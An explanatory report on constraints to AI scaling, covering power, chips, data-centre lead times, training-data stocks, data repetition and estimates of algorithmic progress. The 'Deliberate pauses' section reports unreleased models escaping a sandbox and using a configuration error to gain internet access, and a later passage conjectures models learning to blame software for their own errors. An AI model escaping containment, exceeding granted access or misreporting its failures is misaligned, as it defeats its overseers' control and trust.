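Epoch AI based its power forecast on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,000 chips that needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit calculation to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long, which would spread the energy use over more days. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts.

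In January 2026 the world's installed AI chips needed over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and by July Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the total in the tens of gigawatts. The 2024 forecast gave the best-supplied US company about a third of 30 GW in 2030, or 10 GW. OpenAI forecasts internally that it will pass 10 GW in 2027, and some outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. These are plans and projections, but they are about three years ahead of the 2024 forecast's central case. The largest single sites are now near 1 GW, and the record size has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace a 5 GW site, the top of the 2024 forecast's range for 2030, would appear in the second half of 2028.

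The cost of power is not the main problem. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that new gas plants and their fuel would add about 20% to the cost of the chips. It expected this figure to reach 40% by 2030, because a dollar spent on chips would buy eight times as much computing, and each unit of computing would need a quarter as much power. Each dollar of chips would therefore need twice as much power.

Connecting a power plant to the grid takes longer than building it. A gas or solar plant can be built in under two years, but a new generator in the United States waits about five years on average for a grid connection. A transmission line takes about ten years to complete, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Companies can shorten the wait by generating power on site, but this has led to disputes. Two utilities challenged Amazon's purchase of 960 megawatts from a neighbouring nuclear plant,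 arguing that Amazon would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

Power suppliers were less confident than Epoch AI. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said it would be hard to find a site for a 5 GW data centre, and he saw pipelines as an obstacle to relying on gas. Epoch AI itself thought that growth beyond about 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort.

### Chips and memory

Nvidia designs its chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. In 2024 the shortage was in advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and in the memory itself. The processors were not scarce, since that year's H100s needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant production line. TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026.

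Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30 to 100% a year. The range was wide because industry forecasts differed. TSMC forecast 50% annual growth in demand for AI servers, while AMD expected 70% for data-centre chips, and both figures included price rises. The computing power sold has since grown 2.5-fold a year. If the speed of each chip rises about 1.4-fold a year, as it has in large training runs, the number of chips is growing by nearly 80% a year, in the upper half of the forecast range. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's own chips by Broadcom, which supplies them, rose about 65% in one quarter of 2026 to roughly 800,000, and that their total computing power doubled because the average chip was also faster.

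A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can obtain a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must reach 100 million. The world had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring the total to 125 million by the end of 2027. TSMC can provide some of this growth by converting capacity that now makes chips for phones and computers. Later growth needs new factories, which take four to five years, so a factory that a company commits to now will add little before 2031.

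Memory may now be the tighter constraint. In 2024 makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast type that AI chips use, had sold nearly all their output until 2026, and much of the growth in output came from converting production lines for ordinary memory. SK Hynix, the leading maker, projected 60% annual growth in demand, while one analyst firm projected 45% growth in the volume produced. The 60% figure probably refers to revenue, so both projections could be right if prices rose. By May 2026, memory accounted for nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Either a shortage or chips that carry more memory would produce that result.

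### The time it takes to build

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes 2.1 years to build. It uses satellite images, permits and company statements to measure the time from the first visible clearing of land until at least 1 GW is running. The estimate therefore excludes time spent finding a site and getting any permits before construction. Individual projects range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

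Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will not commit a trillion dollars at once when the returns are uncertain. They fund one step, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Larger steps take longer to build, so investors wait longer between decisions.

| What a laboratory needs | Its investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
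| Bought chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On this account, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, although the essay also mentions eight months. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but the longer waits would delay that to about 2035.

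So far, events have gone against the forecast. OpenAI's compute spending has since grown about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The essay's main example of a slow project was Meta's Hyperion site, due in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest data centre. Companies have also signed for new capacity well before knowing how much the last round earned. The chip-factory stage of the argument remains untested because no laboratory has invested $300 billion.

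### The 2024 forecast so far

The forecast of fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. For September 2026 it gives 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is at the top of the uncertain range for GPT-6 Astra.

The forecast leaves room for slower growth. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 400 times larger than Grok 4's, and growth of only threefold a year would reach it at the end of 2030. Power and chip supply are both growing fast enough for this. But Epoch AI left open whether companies would invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required, which is now the most doubtful part of the forecast. In its 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still found that the trends could feasibly continue, and it named investor sentiment, tight regulation and supply bottlenecks among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

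### If spending stops rising

Compute would keep growing even if spending stayed flat, because each year's budget would buy better chips than the last, adding to those already installed. The table shows the world's stock of compute as a multiple of its level when spending stopped rising. It assumes that purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year until then and that no chips retire. The slower rate of chip improvement, 1.3-fold, is You's figure for the historical norm.

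| Years later | Purchases keep growing 2.5-fold | Flat spending, chips improve 1.49-fold | Flat spending, chips improve 1.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 16 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 98 | 13 | 8 |

The stock of compute would nearly double in the first year, because one year's purchases are large compared with everything bought before. Its growth rate would then fall towards the rate at which chips improve. Training compute could keep growing quickly for longer than the total if developers moved chips from experiments to training. According to the lead-times essay, this could sustain fivefold growth for one or two years.

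In the long run, though, the difference is large. A tenfold increase in compute takes about 17 months at fivefold growth a year, but almost six years at 1.49-fold. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so that progress equal to the first six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

### Deliberate pauses

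OpenAI also chose to stop some training in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

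OpenAI resumed training frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. On 22 October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified the fixes.

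Pauses this short barely affect the trend. At fivefold annual growth, training compute rises by about 5% in 11 days, and data-centre construction continues during the pause. A pause would have to last many months, or cover several developers, to slow growth as much as a year of flat capital spending would.

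## Training data: quantity, quality and supply

Pretraining also requires text, and the supply of human writing cannot be expanded the way chip production can. Data had the widest range of any constraint in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of the largest possible run. The best-known estimate of when text will run short is in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a revision of a 2022 paper.

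### How fast training sets grow

Epoch AI finds that the training sets of language models have grown 3.7-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues included only large language models, about 80 from 2010 to 2024, and found growth of 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0. The lower figure fits recent leading models better. In Epoch AI's list, training sets grew about 2.5-fold a year between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, from 370 billion to 36 trillion tokens.

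Growth in compute explains most of this. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20. Substituting that into the formula for training compute, C = 6ND, gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

D = √(20C / 6)

A pretraining run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated total for Grok 4, would call for 41 trillion tokens and a model of 2 trillion parameters. After a year of fivefold growth, the budget would be 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the formula gives 91 trillion tokens and 4.6 trillion parameters. Data grows by the square root of five, or 2.24, because the formula splits the increase in compute equally between data and model size.

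The last column below applies this formula to the training compute in Epoch AI's list.

| Model | Date | Training set (trillions) | Compute-optimal amount (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 (estimated) | March 2023 | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 | 30 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 | 4.0 |

Developers used to train models on too little text, but they now use more than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter requires, which Villalobos and colleagues call overtraining. A model overtrained by a factor of five is trained on 100 tokens per parameter, and it needs √5 times as much text as a model that follows the rule and uses the same compute. A year of growth in compute would increase the text required by the same factor.

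### The stock of human text

To estimate how much text exists, Villalobos and colleagues started with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. Pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public web archive, averaged 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These central estimates imply about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

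They then adjusted for quality and repeated use. Filtering experiments suggested that developers can train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without hurting performance much. Training on the same text several times increases its value, by a factor they capped at five. With both adjustments, the effective stock is around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

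Villalobos and colleagues project that a training run will use the whole stock of text in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Overtraining by a factor of five brings the date forward to 2027, and by a factor of 100 to 2025. The 2022 version of the paper projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date later because subsequent work showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training text than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimated stock fivefold, and that repeating data does less harm than they had assumed.

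The forecast date for using up the stock of text depends less on the size of the stock than the wide interval suggests. The stock is expected to grow by at most 10% a year while demand more than doubles each year, so a tenfold error in the stock moves the date by about three years. Training compute has also kept to the forecast trend since then. The stock was expected to run out when training runs reached about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the estimate for Grok 4, and fivefold annual growth from July 2025 reaches that level in mid-2028. If half of a run's compute goes to reinforcement learning, which needs no web text, the date is about five months later.

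### Checks on the stock since 2024

The forecast counts only human text, but a growing share of web pages contain AI-generated text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages archived between 2019 and August 2026 and corrected for the detectors' errors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, and the share was rising by 8 percentage points a year. It was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. Archived pages from before 2022 are unaffected, so the existing stock of human text has not shrunk, but the web's growth is no longer a good measure of growth in human writing.

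Other studies have found text that Common Crawl, the usual archive, misses. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) estimates that it missed roughly 6 trillion high-quality tokens across more than 100 crawls. Even that figure, which ignores duplicates and extrapolates from a few crawls, is only 2% of the effective stock. Long documents may matter more, because Common Crawl used to cut off any file at one megabyte. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) reports that in one collection of PDFs, the truncated documents were 23% of the files but held 63% of the text. Common Crawl raised the cap in March 2025, but the new cap would still truncate documents holding 30% of the collection's text.

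The filtering adjustment may also be too strict. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares a raw pool of web text with filtered versions, the smallest of which keeps 2.1% of the pool. Filtered data gives better results when compute is scarce, but the unfiltered pool gives the best results when there is enough compute. If this holds for frontier models, some of the 60% to 90% of web text that Villalobos and colleagues discarded is usable, and the effective stock is several times larger.

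Researchers disagree on whether the shortage has begun. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) assumes that frontier developers have exhausted high-quality public text, while *FLUX* (2026) claims that the limit is now poor processing rather than data availability. The disagreement is partly about what counts as high quality and partly about language. Chinese makes up just 1.3% of web content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

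### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to find out what a second or a tenth pass over the same text is worth. In one comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model made four passes over 44 billion tokens and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model that read 178 billion different ones. They fitted a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would do as much good:

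D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* a fitted constant of about 15. The table gives the result for different numbers of passes.

| Passes | Worth in passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

For up to four passes through the data, repeated text is almost as useful as new text. Beyond about 16 passes, further repetition adds very little. The formula cannot predict that repetition will make a model worse, although some of the models got worse partway through training, including those trained for 44 passes.

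Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found a much lower limit. They compared each repeated run with single-pass runs of the same model, one on the same text and one on an equal amount of fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one at every budget. But the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. This gives 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula puts that point at about 25 passes. Part of this gap may exist because their full scaling law attributes some of the damage to oversized models instead of to repeated text.

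Chai and Xiong also explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. The extra loss from repetition depends on the number of repeats multiplied by model size and divided by the amount of unique text. When the amount of unique text was fixed, the best number of passes through it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew with the model, the best number of passes hardly changed. A frontier developer who has run out of new text is working with a fixed amount.

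The order of repetition matters too. With the same text and number of passes, repeating one portion several times before starting the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a very large penalty. If repeated text is worth half as much as new text after 5.5 passes, repetition roughly triples the effective stock of text. If it reaches half value after 10.6 passes, the effective stock grows more than fivefold. Both estimates are consistent with the adjustment that Villalobos and colleagues made, but the largest model in these experiments was hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model. A different model design might also make better use of each pass. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) claims that diffusion models do so by learning to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token.

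### Synthetic text

Paying people to write more is impractical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Generating text with models is far cheaper. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year.

Model-generated text contains the model's own errors and typical patterns. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which training repeatedly on such text made the output more uniform and less realistic, and others in which further rounds helped less or did harm. Mixing generated text with human text, or making it more varied, reduces the damage. Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check it. AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that proves geometry theorems, trained entirely on synthetic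 data. Ordinary prose can't be checked this way, and in 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought it unclear whether the success would carry over.

However, training text can be useful without resembling natural text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Common Crawl had the word frequencies closest to those of the test texts, but models trained on it did not do especially well on practical tasks. Rewritten text could therefore be better training data than the original. To determine whether rewriting helps when data is scarce, researchers would need to compare rewriting a small, good collection with simply repeating it.

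### Other media and private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, assuming about 30 tokens per image or second of video. They judged this too little to prevent a bottleneck, since demand for data more than doubles each year. It is also uncertain how much a model learns about language from pictures. They cited one study in which training on an even mix of text and other media improved results on both.

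The evidence for computer code is better. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced part of a text collection with Python programs and found that this could double the effective amount of data, even on tests in natural language only. Scientific records are another large source. In a 2015 forecast, genomics alone would produce 2 million to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025, but nobody has shown that such data improves language models in general.

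Social media and private messages contain about a quadrillion tokens each. Training on all of this text would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, according to Villalobos and colleagues, and would grossly violate users' privacy. Competing companies also hold different parts of it, so no single developer could train on all of it.

### Environments that generate experience

A training environment is a simulated setting, such as a game, a website or a computer terminal, in which a model acts and a program scores the outcome. It generates new training data for as long as the developer pays for compute. AlphaZero learned board games this way, by playing against itself. Developers now commission close copies of commercial websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, along with recordings of people using them.

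However, someone has to build each environment, and the skills a model learns there may not transfer to other tasks, just as Tan and colleagues' models gained little outside mathematics. Faults in the environment are another risk. If buttons in a simulated website often fail, a model might learn to blame the software for its own mistakes, though this is conjecture. Companies disclose little about their environments, so outsiders rely largely on interviews, such as those with 18 people in the field that Epoch AI published in January 2026.

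Environments therefore shift the shortage from text to good tasks, a shortage that laboratories can ease by spending more. Two of the largest companies that supply data to AI laboratories each had revenue of about $1 billion in 2025, by one researcher's rough estimate, far less than the laboratories spent on compute.

### Retraining old models on new data

Better text can also improve the model trained with a given amount of compute. In an experiment published in 2026, researchers tried to separate this effect from improvements in the models themselves. They took one openly published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the latest was UltraFineWeb,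 which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages from the wider web. Training compute ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because loss is not comparable across different training texts, the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

| What changed, 2019 to 2025 | Compute saved at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
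| Model recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both together | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

Data accounts for about two thirds of the separate gains on a logarithmic scale. The experimenters concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. But that analysis covers benchmark scores at one budget, with one run per combination. In units of compute, the separate gains multiply to 44, three times the measured joint gain (the yearly rate compounded over six years), so multiplying the two trends overstated their combined effect even in this controlled setting.

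The experimenters stress several limits. Their largest compute budget was tens of millions of times smaller than Grok 4's. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more than large models from carefully chosen text. The unfiltered pool's success at high compute also suggests this. The most important changes to model design may be those that made large runs possible by keeping training stable across many chips, a benefit that a small experiment cannot detect. The experimenters also tuned little beyond the learning rate.

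The choice of test also affected the results. Models trained on The Pile, which includes scientific papers, patents and code, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with everyday multiple-choice questions. The experiment left out synthetic text, writing commissioned from experts and reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the gains since 2024. Its data gains also came mostly from choosing better parts of the same web, and gains of that kind will eventually run out.

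An AI researcher had made the broader argument in August 2025 that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. He pointed out that Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training procedure as Llama 2 but performs far better. Qwen3's training set was larger and included a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. He compared the effect to intensive coaching for an exam. He said he was arguing from experience and had no detailed evidence, and he proposed an experiment much like the one that followed.

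Critics replied that improvements in training data still count as progress. A company that repeatedly finds a missing skill and builds training material for it could automate many jobs, even if the resulting model learns less efficiently than a person. On this argument the gains are not superficial, but the cost of adding each new skill matters more.

A second objection concerned the size of data's contribution. Studies that traced past gains to specific algorithms could explain all but a factor of about three. But those studies measure loss on a fixed text, and better data mainly improves performance on tasks, so they barely test the claim. One of the researchers behind the estimate also said that the remaining factor need not come from data. The retraining experiment is more direct evidence, and it supports the claim for small models. It remains unclear whether data also contributed more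 than design in frontier models, because some design changes save more compute as models grow.

### Where data enters the multiplication

Training compute grows fivefold a year, and growth in the quantity of data accounts for a factor of about 2.2 of that. Multiplying the two trends to get 11-fold growth would therefore count the same tokens twice. Improvements in data quality count as software progress, following Epoch AI's classification.

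The supply of text limits what compute can achieve. A developer with a fixed amount of text can still build a larger model, which reduces the Chinchilla formula's penalty for limited model size but not its penalty for limited data. With the corrected constants, even an infinitely large model would gain only as much as 56 times more compute would provide if text were plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues, using the original constants, put this ceiling at about 100 times. If compute grows fivefold a year, these ceilings equal between two and a half and three years of normal progress in pretraining, though reaching them would take far more compute than that progress normally does.

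## Software progress: the same performance for less compute

Each year, developers need less compute to train a model to a given level of performance. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from under threefold to about sixtyfold. When researchers tested individual innovations, most had small effects. Much of the measured progress appeared to come from two changes whose benefits grow with compute.

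### Reading a gain off two curves

The compute-equivalent gain of an innovation is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss and the new method needs C/f, the gain is f. To measure it, researchers can train models of several sizes with each method, fit a scaling law to each method's results, and compare the compute at which the two curves reach the same loss.

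Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for the transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time. After subtracting a loss floor of 1.9, they obtained these fits:

- LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067
- modern transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093

The first formula gives a reducible loss of about 2.88 for an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP. Setting the second formula equal to 2.88 and solving for C shows that the transformer reaches the same loss with 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. This is about 14 times less compute, so the transformer's gain is about 14. The same calculation for an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP gives a gain of only 7.

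The gain grows with compute because the transformer's curve is steeper. If the exponents were equal, the curves would be parallel on a log-log plot and the gain would be the same at every scale. An innovation whose gain changes with compute is called scale-dependent, and its gain means little unless the amount of compute is also stated.

### How researchers arrived at eight months

Most estimates of the overall rate come from records of past models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for over 400 language models on three standard text collections. For 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023, they had the loss, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data. They wanted to know how much the loss had fallen beyond what larger models and more data would explain.

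They started with the Chinchilla formula and let both penalties shrink over time:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b set how fast each penalty shrinks. A smaller penalty for model size has the same effect as a larger model. After t years, software progress is therefore worth multiplying the parameters by e^(at/α) and the data by e^(bt/β). Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so the two factors multiply, and the compute needed for a given loss halves in

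T = ln 2 / (a/α + b/β)

The team compared about 90 versions of this formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. Their preferred version omits the floor E, which they could not estimate precisely from the data. It gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), equivalent to 2.7-fold progress a year (1.8 to 6.3). The ten best versions together give a similar halving time of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

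Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extrapolated from 2014 to 2023 and calculated that software progress had been worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. They called this extrapolation naive because they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data.

The preferred formula also assumes that software progress shifts the scaling curve without changing its slope. Versions in which the exponents changed over time predicted the held-out models almost as well (R² of 0.88 to 0.91, against about 0.91 for the preferred formula). The historical record therefore cannot show whether better methods shifted the curve or made it steeper.

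The formula also treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. The estimate is too low if those with the most compute also had the best methods, because it attributes some of the effect of their skill to compute, and too high if the best methods came from developers with little compute. The formula can't separate better training text from better use of the same text, so it measures software progress as a whole, even though the paper calls it algorithmic progress.

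### Estimates from benchmark scores

Newer estimates use benchmark scores instead of loss. Each benchmark is useful only for a few years, until the best models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

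capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the software. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The weak point is k, because estimating it requires models trained with the same recipe at different scales, and the team had enough data for only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first two families gave rates of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 gave twentyfold. Including the uncertainty in each family, the range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. The team could not explain why Llama 3.1 was different. They also assumed that gains are the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this.

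The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Scher used a simpler method. He took scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks and set a threshold every five points. For each threshold, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the fall in compute. The median fall was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the thresholds he trusted most was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

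| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language-model loss, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability of frontier models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, data alone | Cheapest model at each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | |
| Scher, overall judgement | The same, for the following year | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

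### Why the estimates differ more than tenfold

Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly someone can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Progress at the frontier is the increase, due to better methods, in the highest capability that a given amount of compute can reach. Catch-up can be faster because a follower can learn from the leader's model. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capability of the larger model it learned from and used 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models known to be distilled, while Scher kept them because followers will have access to existing models in practice.

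The newer estimates also include some post-training. If the roughly tenfold saving that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning methods happened once within the two and a half years that Scher studied, it would multiply the measured annual rate by about 2.5. Combined with the 2.7-fold annual rate for pretraining, that would give nearly sevenfold a year. Scher also scored each reasoning model at its highest effort without counting the extra test-time compute, so some of the compute saved in training was used at test time instead.

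The rest of the gap may be partly noise. Scher's method selects the model that used the least compute at each threshold, so an underestimate of one model's compute can distort the whole trend line. The slopes in his main set range from 2.1-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later, apparently with much less compute, but methods did not improve that much in a week.

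Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with large amounts of compute. When Scher removed them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, so Shah withdrew that objection. The median is therefore the better summary of Scher's data. Shah still thought it overstated catch-up, because developers train newer models more heavily for benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time.

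Two Alibaba models show the kind of progress that Scher measured. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and used roughly a tenth of the training compute. It still outperformed the older model when it could reason before answering, but it used many more tokens per answer, so it cost more to run. Even before post-training, the newer base model roughly matched the older one, but its lead came from post-training and longer answers.

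Scher and Shah also forecast how much the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall in the year to September 2026. Scher expected it to fall 20-fold, and Shah expected about 13-fold. They therefore disagreed less about the trend in benchmark scores than about how much of it counts as better software.

### Testing innovations one at a time

Experiments avoid many of these problems because researchers can change the method and hold everything else fixed. Gundlach and colleagues began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

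| Modern component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order instead of the original method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function for the processing units | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

Each of these gains is less than a factor of 2, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. When the team replaced four modern components with older ones at the same time, the product of the separate gains was 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. With the switch from the LSTM to the transformer included, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

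Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components depend on one another. They compare this to putting the engine of a 1908 Ford Model T into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Replacing a single component in a modern transformer may similarly exaggerate that component's importance.

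The size of the shortfall depends on the measurement method. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from fitted scaling laws. Individual training curves give 2.7 for the four modern components together, much closer to the predicted 3.55, and 5.9 for the full change from the LSTM. Both methods show that multiplying separate gains overstates the total, but neither gives a reliable correction factor.

The experiments left out some innovations that are hard to test in small models. The team used other studies to estimate gains by a factor of about 2 from mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), up to 3 from better data and about 1.6 from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76. If the total gain was 22,000, a factor of about 290 remains unexplained.

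### Two changes that account for most of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues propose that the missing factor arises because some gains grow with compute. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. A transformer with older components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's 0.093. The choice of optimiser also made little difference to the slope. Only the switch from the LSTM, whose exponent was 0.067, to the transformer made the curve much steeper.

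The second scale-dependent change was the move from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute. The two rules diverge as compute budgets grow, so a developer who follows Kaplan's wastes more and more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching using the published formulas instead of measuring it.

They then extrapolated the gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's compute in 2023. They left out better data and tokenisation because they considered those estimates too uncertain. The last column gives each change's share on a logarithmic scale.

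| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla allocation | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts designs and the other innovations tested | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

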